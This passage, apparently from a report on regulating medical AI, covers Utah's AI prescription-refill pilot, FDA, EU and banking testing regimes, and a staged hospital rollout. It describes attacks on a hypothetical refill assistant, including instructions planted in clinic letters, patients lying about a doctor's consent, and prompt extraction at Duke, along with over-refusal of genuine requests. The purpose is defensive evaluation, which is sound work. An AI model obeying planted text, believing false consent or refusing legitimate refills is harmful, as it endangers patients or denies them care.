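The doctors who advise the state on licensing objected for a different reason. In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. The members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and they argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The letter doesn't mention Mindgard or manipulation.

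The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state had adopted some of the many changes they suggested.

This answer was reasonable for the first phase, but it doesn't apply to the third, in which doctors would see only a sample of renewals after they had gone out. The pilot exists to find out whether that would be safe. The state also described its outside reviewers as medical specialists, public health experts and regulators. People with that background would probably notice a missing blood test, but they would be less likely to ask what happens when a patient argues with the model.

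The board's objections had some effect. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, examined whether Doctronic should have to consult the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists improvements to the pilot, including better access to records, outside validation of the company's data, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by July the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeat. The board's chair, Alan Smith, was still concerned about the blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer after the original prescription.

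The board and the office discussed a joint working group at a meeting on 18 June. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), Nikhil Jaiswal, first author on the JAMA Internal Medicine commentary, told the board that regulators should consider what an AI tool could produce as well as what it currently does. His point is close to Mindgard's concern. A week later the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

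### Nine months of results

The first results covered five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with those recommendations 91 per cent of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI referred the other 28 per cent to a doctor, as ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports.

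These figures mean that the AI recommended a renewal the doctor did not endorse in about six or seven of every 100 cases. In the third phase, most of those renewals would go out without a doctor seeing them. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because the state's slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and the disagreements analysed by about the third month ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". However, Doctronic supplied that analysis, and its own employees reviewed the cases.

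Later figures come from company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published on 22 October. As Nonalgorithmic summarises them, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic has publicly reported 97 per cent agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians were checking the results for the state and had raised safety concerns about 13 renewals in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI.

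The summary doesn't include the number of renewals the volunteers reviewed, so the 13 can't be converted into a failure rate. The rate would be about 2 per cent if they reviewed 600 renewals and 10 per cent if they reviewed 130, not counting cases in which only one of the two doctors objected. The 13 flagged renewals don't contradict the company's statement that no patient was harmed, since a doctor may have stopped them or the patient may have been lucky. But they show why a developer's agreement rate needs an outside check.

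It is also unclear why the AI completed so few requests. If it still recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, 600 completed renewals would correspond to about 830 decisions. Roughly 1,500 requests would then have ended before the AI reached a decision, perhaps because the drug was not on the list or the patient gave up during the identity check. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, has said that the system is overly cautious and often refers uncontroversial cases to doctors. A breakdown of the unfinished requests would show whether the system refuses too many requests.

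The low numbers also affect the timetable. If the first phase requires 250 refills in each of nine groups, it needs 2,250 in all, and fewer than 600 refills could have completed at most two groups. At that pace, the first phase would take almost three years, but the agreement can last no more than two. The state could let each group move on separately, but it would then have to decide what to do with drugs that few patients request. Doctronic advertises its "authority to renew prescriptions without a physician in the loop" on its undated page about the drug list. A patient who read this during the first phase might not have realised that a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

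None of these results measures how well the system resists manipulation. The doctors reviewed ordinary requests, and nobody knows whether any of the patients tried to mislead the system.

Utah has meanwhile extended its experiment beyond renewals. In October 2026 it authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new round of pilots also includes physical therapy after childbirth, and that this time the state has brought in outside evaluators.

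## Rules and proposals that join documents to testing

Utah's agreement with Doctronic left the company and interested outsiders to decide whether to test the system by attacking it. Under some other rules, document reviewers can demand an adversarial test or receive a report of one. US law on connected medical devices, the EU's AI Act and EU banking law each do this differently. The FDA has also published ideas for evaluating generative AI that include adversarial testing, but they are not policy.

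### Security tests in a US submission

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, have processes that keep the device secure, and list the device's software components. The FDA asks for attack tests in its guidance on device cybersecurity, though the section itself doesn't mention them. The agency revised the guidance in June 2025 and updated it in February 2026 to match the new quality rules.

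Under that guidance, the manufacturer checks that each security control works, feeds the device malformed and unexpected input, scans it for known weaknesses and arranges a penetration test. The test report should state the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration, methods and results. If an outside firm did the work, the FDA wants the firm's original report, not the manufacturer's summary. The manufacturer adds its own assessment of the findings and explains any repair it has postponed.

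The FDA's reviewers can clear a device despite a bad result if there is a good reason for fixing the fault later, but they can refuse clearance if the manufacturer can't adequately explain a finding. The report stays confidential, so a hospital has to ask the manufacturer for it.

These tests suit an infusion pump better than a chatbot. A penetration tester usually tries to break into a device, read its data or take over its functions. The tester could do all of that to the refill assistant without checking whether a patient can talk it into an early opioid refill. The FDA's draft guidance on AI submissions adds threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to fool a model. A reviewer can reasonably treat a lying patient or a planted sentence as unexpected input and ask for a test. However, section 524B covers only devices, and the refill assistant may not be one.

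### The notified body's power to test

Annex VII of the AI Act sets out how a notified body assesses a high-risk system from its technical documentation. The notified body may require the developer to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. It can have full access to the training and test data where it needs them, but can demand the trained model only after other reasonable means of checking have failed. Even that demand might not work for the refill assistant, because the developer rents the model and can't hand it over.

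If a notified body finds that the system doesn't meet the requirements, it refuses the certificate and gives its reasons. It also informs the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for the developer to get a certificate from one of them instead. If the training data is at fault, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again. After granting a certificate, the notified body can run further tests during its regular audits.

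The main testing powers in Annex VII will not apply to medical devices before August 2028, but the EU's Medical Device Regulation already lets a notified body demand further tests or carry them out itself.

Neither law requires the extra tests to be attacks. The notified body decides what is adequate, and one that has spent decades assessing pumps and implants may accept repeated runs on noisy data as proof of robustness. The body also needs staff who know how to attack a language model. Because the developer pays its fees, the body has some reason not to do more than the law requires.

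### Attacks on live banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires the most important banks to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Supervisors select the firms. Testers then imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to attack each bank, using research by an outside intelligence firm.

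The testers attack the live systems behind critical functions such as payments, including systems that suppliers run for the bank. A small control team inside the bank knows about the exercise, but the staff who defend the systems do not. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them, for example by giving them a login, so that they can also test what lies beyond the obstacle. The largest banks must hire outside testers. Others may use their own staff but must bring in outsiders for every third test.

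Afterwards the attackers and defenders replay the attack together, and the supervisor receives a summary of the findings and the bank's plan for repairs. The supervisor issues an attestation that the bank ran the test properly, which supervisors in other EU countries recognise. The test has no pass mark, so a bank whose defences failed badly can still receive the attestation.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Target | Who sees the results | What follows a failure |
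|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA security testing | The manufacturer or a firm it hires | The connected device and related systems | FDA reviewers | A repair or a reason for delay; the FDA can refuse clearance |
| AI Act, Annex VII | The developer, or the notified body if it is not satisfied | The high-risk AI system | The notified body | Refusal of the certificate, with reasons |
| DORA | Outside testers, or partly the bank's own | Live systems behind critical functions | The bank; its supervisor gets a summary | A repair plan that goes to the supervisor |

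A hospital could usefully copy the practice of helping testers past an obstacle. If the refill assistant's filter stops every attack for a week, the hospital can switch it off in the test copy to see whether anything else would stop them. The hospital should not copy the practice of testing on a live system, because an overdose can't be reversed as a wrong payment often can. DORA's tests would also miss much of what matters in a chatbot. They would cover a bank's customer chatbot only if it supported a critical function, and the testers would probably treat it as a way into the bank without checking whether it gives customers ruinous advice about loans.

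### The FDA's risk grid

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published the 30-page discussion paper in which it also proposed master files for foundation models. The paper contains 26 questions, and the comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA states that the paper does not set out the evidence it will expect in future submissions or address whether the agency's current legal powers would allow these approaches. The paper sets no requirements that a developer could breach or a reviewer could cite.

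Binding rules may be a long way off. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through individual decisions. A hospital committee can borrow from the FDA's new discussion paper now, because it sets its own conditions.

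The paper's starting point is a grid for judging risk. One axis runs through four levels of independence, which the refill assistant can illustrate.

| Level | What the refill assistant might do at this level |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | List the common side effects of a drug |
| Action-directing information | Tell a patient to stop taking it |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | Draft a refill for the pharmacist to approve |
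| Fully autonomous action | Send the refill to the pharmacy itself |

The other axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department ranks high, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

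The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. It would look at realistic conversations from start to finish, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions. It would count sending everyone to hospital as a harm, as well as failing to send someone who needs to go. The agency is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for clinicians, because patients are less able to tell whether an answer is reliable, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

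Covington points out that the grid doesn't specify which functions count as devices, how much testing each position would require, or how the positions relate to Classes I, II and III. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, with independence standing in for the probability of harm. This works for honest errors, which a supervising clinician may catch, but it leaves a gap for misuse, because the probability of an attack depends more on who can get text to the model. A refill assistant that reads letters from outside clinics would occupy the same place on the grid as one that reads none, although only the first can receive a planted instruction in a letter.

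### Ten elements to benchmark

The FDA would evaluate a device in two stages before release, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Benchmarking means running large numbers of non-clinical tests on "the final user-facing device", not on the foundation model alone. The paper lists ten elements, and the developer and the agency would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The first two columns below follow Innolitics' account.

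| Element | What the tests would look for | Example for the refill assistant |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising emergencies | Slow, missing or needless escalation; false reassurance | It sends the man with chest pain for help, but not every patient with heartburn |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation, gradual drift; over-refusal | It resists a false claim of consent and still drafts a genuine early refill |
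| S.3 Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated facts | It refers a question about a disputed side effect to the pharmacist |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications, interactions, special populations | It notices that two of a patient's drugs interact |
| E.2 Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions; conclusions reached too early | It asks whether she means hydroxyzine or hydralazine |
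| E.3 Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, units, implausible values | It queries a dose ten times the usual one |
| E.4 Communication | Reading level, empathy, coercive language, excessive trust by users | It explains "twice daily" to someone who reads poorly |
| R.1 Robustness | Repeated runs, rewordings, changed order, long conversations | It gives the same advice for ten wordings |
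| R.2 Subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | It understands patients who write in dialect |
| A.1 Acting as an agent | Safe planning, recognition of tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | It stops when the pharmacy system returns an error |

S.2 comes closest to adversarial testing as this reference uses the term. It covers use outside the stated purpose, deliberate manipulation and injected instructions. A device that refuses legitimate requests would also fail. If the FDA adopted S.2, a submission that dismissed manipulation as abnormal use would be obviously incomplete.

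It is less clear that a benchmark is the right form for such a test. Lenz describes benchmarking as well-defined, reusable tests that measure performance at one point in time. Such tests suit E.1 because drug interactions don't change in response to the exam. Attackers do, as Nasr and colleagues showed with their adapted attacks. Innolitics likes the idea of one common exam because reviewers could compare scores across products, but for S.2 a published exam would soon become a list of attacks to block. The FDA lists contamination, where test questions have leaked into a model's training data, among the weaknesses of public benchmarks. For S.2, the agency would need secret, frequently renewed attacks, or human and automated testers who adapt to the device.

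The agency also suggests that developers set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and that graders, including any AI grader, be independent of both the device maker and the model's supplier. Independent grading is sensible but incomplete, because it cannot correct for attacks that are too easy. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could maintain the test sets and run parts of the assessment, which would better address that problem.

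### Confirmation in the clinic

The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms. In a retrospective evaluation, the device processes inputs from real past patients. In shadow deployment, it runs on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from those giving care. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play the patients. Clinicians can also judge how the device handled real cases. The most demanding form is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, though the FDA says not every device would need one.

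Innolitics ranks these methods in order of increasing rigour, but the higher-ranked ones don't necessarily give better evidence about misuse. A past patient's messages can't respond to what the assistant says, so a retrospective evaluation can't show what happens when somebody argues with it. Shadow deployment works for refill drafts, because the pharmacist doesn't need to see them, but it hardly works for the conversation, because a patient has to read an answer before she can reply. Trial volunteers who know that researchers are watching will seldom lie to get opioids. The actors are the most useful for testing manipulation, because the hospital can ask them to lie, persist and change their stories.

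Where a question has no single correct answer, the agency suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. This comparison would be informative in tests of manipulation, because pharmacists also believe some false claims about a doctor's consent. If they accept one in ten, it would be unreasonable to expect the assistant to reject them all. But a patient can rarely try fifty versions of the same story on a pharmacist in one evening, as they could with the assistant, so the comparison should allow the actor as many attempts with the assistant as a real patient would have.

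### Proposals to license AI like a clinician

The FDA took the idea of testing competency from proposals to oversee medical AI as society oversees doctors. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, describes the proposal by Bakul Patel, who works on digital health at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard. They argue that no premarket assessment could cover every possible interaction with a generative tool or capture everything it does after release. Instead, an AI tool would pass the examinations that clinicians take, work under expert supervision as doctors do in residency, and undergo regular recertification. The FDA could run the system, or a new public-private national review board could certify tools and withdraw their certificates.

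Patel and Blumenthal call this "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism". The FDA also cites a licensing framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026. The FDA's version would borrow only the framework's method of assessment and keep the ordinary law on devices.

The analogy is appealing because no medical school tests a student on every patient she might meet, but it depends on exam results predicting behaviour elsewhere. Exam results are poor predictors for language models that fail licensing-style questions once the questions are altered. A human candidate who knows that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy will not usually forget it when the question is rephrased.

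A licence also covers one doctor, whose mistakes affect her own patients, whereas a model's weakness is present at every hospital that uses the same configuration. An attacker who finds it at one hospital can try it at the others. A supplier can also update the model after it has been tested. Recertification would help only if each change triggered it, because a model can change many times between annual tests.

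Supervised practice seems the most useful part of the proposal, although it needs supervisors who have time for it. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, supported the general approach but told Craven that clinicians are already stretched thin and can't realistically audit every output. That concern applies directly to the refill assistant's pharmacist.

In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and fear confusion between regulators. A similar conflict has already occurred in Utah, where a state AI office waived licensing rules and the state's own medical board objected.

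### What the commenters wanted

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice. The commenters included patients, providers and device companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

Much of the disagreement is about who should be responsible. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to answer for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA's paper would similarly make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, though clinicians, institutions and payers might have a role, according to MedTech Dive. The providers' argument is strong where the model itself is at fault but weaker for a planted instruction, because the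 hospital, not the developer, decides which clinics' letters the refill assistant reads and which clerks can edit them.

Business groups concentrated on the grid. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that two manufacturers would place similar products in the same position. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of around the actual risk. It also objects to broad claims of "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks. This would help reviewers, because a tester can check whether a device "handles false claims of consent" but not whether it is "competent."

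The Chamber also opposes treating a tool as riskier simply because patients use it. It argues that information for discussion at a later appointment is much less dangerous than a recommendation to change a medicine now. This is true of honest errors, but the argument doesn't address the risk that anyone who registers as a patient can try to misuse the tool, at any hour and as many times as the system allows.

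The American Medical Association called on its website for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which few of the other commenters would reject. They disagree more about what companies should do after release. In 2025, the FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use and received more than 100 responses. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted no new requirements. AdvaMed, the device industry's main lobby group, had already argued that the agency's powers before and after marketing were sufficient for generative AI, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.

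### Less evidence now, more monitoring later

These positions conflict over one proposal in the discussion paper. The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. To do this, the manufacturer could rerun the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

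Innolitics, which proposed this trade to the FDA's advisory committee in November 2024, argues that a premarket study measures one version of a product on one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Monitoring, it says, covers the version that patients use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The American Hospital Association has shown some sympathy for the idea, suggesting in comments to the FDA that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Innolitics' clients would benefit from a lighter premarket burden, but its point about versions is sound.

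Monitoring is particularly good at detecting changes the model's supplier makes after launch, which no pre-launch study could find. Suppose the refill assistant runs 500 fixed test questions every night and usually fails five. An alarm set at ten failures would go off by chance about once a month. If an update doubled the failure rate, the alarm would go off on a little over half of the following nights, so the hospital would usually know within two or three days. This assumes that failures vary independently from night to night.

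Sampling real conversations is much slower. If reviewers see a random share of the cases and recognise only some of the failures among them, then:

average number of failures up to the first detection = 1 / (share reviewed × share recognised)

If reviewers check 5 per cent of drafts and recognise 80 per cent of the failures they see, the first failure they notice will on average be the 25th. That number doesn't depend on the failure rate, so a rare fault produces as many bad drafts before its discovery as a common one, but takes longer to find. At 100,000 drafts a year, reviewers would find a fault that affects one draft in a thousand after about three months on average, and one that affects one in ten thousand after two and a half years.

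The share recognised differs greatly between the four kinds of misuse.

| Kind of misuse | What monitoring would pick up | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The wrong drug, if reviewers can also see the medication list | Weeks to years, depending on how common the error is; sooner if patients complain |
| Use outside the stated purpose | Unexpected topics, which software can flag in every conversation | Days for the pattern, but too late for the man with chest pain |
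| Deliberate manipulation | Repeated attempts from one account; a single successful lie looks like an ordinary request | Possibly never, unless someone calls the doctor |
| Third-party attack | A changed dose, if someone compares it with the signed prescription | Immediately with an automatic comparison; otherwise perhaps only when a patient falls ill |

Manipulation is the hardest to find because a successful attempt leaves a normal-looking record. A reviewer reads that the patient's doctor agreed to an early refill, and nothing in the conversation contradicts it. If reviewers recognised only one such lie in ten, an average of 200 would succeed before they caught one. The hospital would do better to stop sampling at random and call the doctor's office about every early opioid refill, which is feasible if there are only a few a week. That check would find the first successful lie, and would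 prevent the harm if made before the pharmacist released the drug.

A third-party attack can also do all its damage between two reviews. If somebody alters a clinic's letter template, 200 patients might receive wrong drafts in one week. A 5 per cent sample would contain about ten of them, so reviewers who had the signed prescriptions would almost certainly notice the errors. But a weekly review could take place after the pharmacist had handled nearly all 200. Rerunning the benchmarks wouldn't reveal the attack, because the model would be behaving exactly as before.

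The trade is therefore reasonable for changes in the model and for mistakes that are fairly common, easy to recognise and reversible, but it is a bad one for manipulation and planted text. The cost argument is also much weaker there, because small companies go bankrupt from clinical trials, not from attack tests. Automated attacks are cheap, and even with pharmacists grading the results, a test of the refill assistant would take weeks rather than years. The FDA could ask for less clinical evidence before marketing and still require S.2.

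The promised monitoring also has to happen, but the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k), and Lenz thinks the paper's ideas for control after marketing may need new legal powers. She adds that the FDA has offered a similar exchange in earlier guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Its reluctance is understandable, because a company has a strong reason to answer the agency's questions before it can sell its product. Once hospitals depend on the product, the agency has to find the fault, prove it and persuade or compel the company to act, while patients continue to use the system.

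## A staged procedure before wide rollout

A hospital can make the most of its influence over a developer by releasing the system in stages and setting the conditions for each stage in advance. Reviewers first check as many of the safety claims in the developer's file as they can from documents. Independent testers then attack the system to check the claims about its behaviour under pressure, and the developer fixes the faults they find. Next, the hospital runs the system with its output hidden from clinicians, writes a safety case, and uses the system for a small number of patients before deciding whether to extend it to the rest.

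No regulator prescribes this exact sequence, but hospitals have used most of its parts. The closest published example is Scout, a tool built at Duke University's health system that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites a source for each statement. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, a limited launch, a security review and, from July 2026, access for 8,306 staff accounts. Scout serves clinicians and does not recommend treatment, but the refill assistant talks to patients, so it needs stricter conditions.

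### Sorting the claims

The refill assistant's reviewer finds 40 safety claims in the file and asks what could prove each one false. If a contract, a diagram or a list of permissions could, the reviewer settles the claim from documents. If a patient or an outsider could disprove it with the right words, the reviewer sends it to the testers. Claims about what pharmacists and patients do day to day need observation. The reviewer assigns 21 claims to document review, 12 to adversarial testing and 7 to observation.

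| Claim in the file | What could prove it false | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot release a prescription | The permissions of its account | Documents |
| The dose check uses a record that no letter can change | The architecture diagram | Documents |
| The model's supplier gives 30 days' notice of changes | The contract | Documents |
| The assistant does not accept false claims of a doctor's consent | A claim that works | Attack |
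| The assistant sends emergencies for help | A message about chest pain that it answers with reassurance | Attack |
| Pharmacists catch 95 per cent of bad drafts | Pharmacists who miss more | Observation |

The documents support 18 of the 21 claims, and the developer supplies missing evidence for two more. The remaining claim, about the dose check, is false because of the medication list fault. The developer switches the check to the signed prescription before the attacks begin, so the testers don't spend days on a known fault. They should still try to make the assistant release a prescription, because the system may not match its documents.

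### Attack, repair and retest

The hospital hires testers whom the developer did not choose and gives them a copy of the deployed configuration with fictional patients. For each of the four kinds of misuse, the testers write 100 attacks, run each one twice, and run 200 matching legitimate requests. The committee decides beforehand that the final retest must have no serious failures. Each retest uses 300 new attacks, all worded differently.

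| Kind of misuse | Serious failures in the first 200 attempts | First repair | Serious failures in 300 new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 6 | Code compares the drug with the medication list and asks the patient about any mismatch | 0 |
| Use outside the stated purpose | 4 | A filter looks for emergencies and shows a fixed message to call an ambulance | 1; then 0 after the developer widened the filter |
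| Deliberate manipulation | 14 | An instruction tells the model to doubt claims of consent | 5; then 0 after a repair in code |
| Third-party attack | 9 | Code stops the assistant from drafting when the prescription has no numerical dose | 0 |

The nine successful letters all concerned prescriptions with instructions such as "as directed", where the code had no number to compare. A pharmacist now handles those requests without a draft.

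The instruction to doubt claims of consent was a poor fix. It cut successful lies from 7 to 1.7 per cent of attempts, but the assistant then refused 118 of 300 genuine requests for early refills, up from 10 of 200. The developer replaced the instruction with code that holds every early opioid request until staff have called the doctor's office. The assistant no longer has to judge who is lying, and in the final retest it refused only 12 of 300 genuine requests.

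If 300 attempts produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate for attacks of this kind below about 1 per cent. This evidence is weaker if the developer can repeat the test until the system passes. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing one retest of this size, but a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. The committee should therefore limit the number of retests or make each one longer than the last.

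Duke's security review also looked at design and behaviour. Testers tried and failed to extract other patients' data from Scout, but they found that an unusual way of writing characters could make it reveal more of its hidden instructions than Duke intended. The review found that an earlier version relied entirely on the hospital's record system to decide which patients a user could see, which a careful reader could have found in the design. Duke resolved the findings before the wider launch, but the review began more than three months after the first users had started. Starting the review that late would be hard to defend for a system that talks to patients.

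### Three kinds of testing in NIST's pilot

A clean retest is weak evidence of how the system serves people who use it normally. The US standards agency NIST combined attacks with two other kinds of testing in its ARIA pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless substitutes for riskier ones, and involved discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around dietary restrictions, and planning trips.

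Model testing used fixed questions to confirm each application's claimed capabilities. Red teamers tried to get the application to break its rules, and field testers used it as ordinary people would. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that 457 people enrolled in the red teaming, which was open to any adult living in the United States. The example scores below, from NIST (2025), run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

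| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each kind of testing produced the highest score for one of the three applications. The trip planner did very well on the fixed questions and worse against attackers. Field testers rated the television guide accurate and free of spoilers, but only middling for helpfulness and completeness. That pattern would fit a chatbot that withholds permitted information, which NIST counted as breaking a rule.

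The scores are rough. The model test of the meal planner consisted of eight questions about hamburgers and hot dogs. *Branching Out* (2025) warns against using the pilot's results to rank models, because the results do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. In 111 of the 741 judgements in one set, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken a rule. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also rules out using the programme for oversight or certification.

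A hospital can still copy the design. In all three examples, the overall score is the worst of the three results. This is a sensible rule for a safety decision because an average would let good answers to fixed questions hide a bad result under attack.

### Running the system out of sight

Shadow deployment, which researchers often call a silent trial, shows how a system performs on a hospital's real data before anyone acts on its output. *STEP* (2026) specifies a frozen system, meaning nobody changes it during the trial.

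*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past images but fell to 0.50 on new patients, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed. The researchers first suspected that the model failed because the new patients were younger, but correcting for age hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the AUC to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. An attacker would have had no reason to look for this fault, and a reviewer could have found it only by comparing image formats.

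Smaller drops in performance seem common. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, a system that looks for side effects of cancer treatment did worse in a three-month silent trial than it had on past records. It matched human reviewers on the severity of side effects in 62 per cent of 884 notes.

Hospitals can also use the silent period to choose settings. For *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system on 13,802 chest X-rays in seven English hospital trusts. They used the results to decide which of the system's 124 possible findings should move an X-ray up the queue, and to prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires of the deploying organisation. However, they assumed that 1 per cent of these patients had cancer rather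 than checking, and measured sensitivity on a separate group of known cases.

Such gaps are widespread. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians found in the same patients. The review also found no formal guidelines for silent trials. In February 2026, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* called this lack "concerning".

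A silent trial cannot replace adversarial testing. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* argues that silent trials catch changes in the data and integration problems, but that finding a model's particular weaknesses requires deliberate probing where guidelines are uncertain. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for stress tests with "adversarial inputs" before patients are exposed, but its examples are scans with metal artefacts and unusual anatomy. A hospital could therefore follow the guide exactly and pass this stage without anyone having tried to deceive the system.

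For four weeks, the refill assistant runs in shadow mode, drafting replies to the refill requests patients already send in writing while pharmacists handle the same requests without seeing the drafts. At 100,000 requests a year, it writes about 7,700 drafts. The developer estimated one excessive dose per thousand drafts, or about eight in total, but the team finds 23. New prescriptions written when patients leave hospital reach the pharmacy system a day late, so both the assistant and the code that checks it were using the old dose. After the team fixes this, it finds 3 excessive doses in about 3,850 drafts over two more weeks.

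The hospital also tests the claim about pharmacists by mixing 100 known errors into a practice queue. The pharmacists catch 83, so they would let through more than three times as many errors as the developer assumed. Evidence from real clinics suggests that even 83 may be a good result. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes.

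### Writing the safety case

By now the hospital has a reviewed file, attack logs and shadow results, but no explanation of why they add up to an acceptable risk. A safety case supplies one. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the top-level claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks while it operates within its defined scope. Smaller claims support it, each with its own argument and evidence. One of the refill assistant's smaller claims might look like this:

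| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Text planted in a clinic letter cannot raise the dose a patient receives |
| Argument | The model may obey the text, but code blocks any draft above the signed prescription, and no letter can change that record |
| Evidence from documents | The architecture diagram and the permissions on the prescription record |
| Evidence from attack | 300 new letters; the model obeyed 171, and the code stopped all 171 |
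| Remaining doubt | A bug in the code, or a signed prescription that is out of date |

Both kinds of evidence are needed here. The documents explain why the result should also hold for untested letters, and the attack shows that the code works as the documents describe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists red teaming as one of several forms of empirical evidence. Ding and colleagues argue that a medical model's safety case must include adversarial evaluation.

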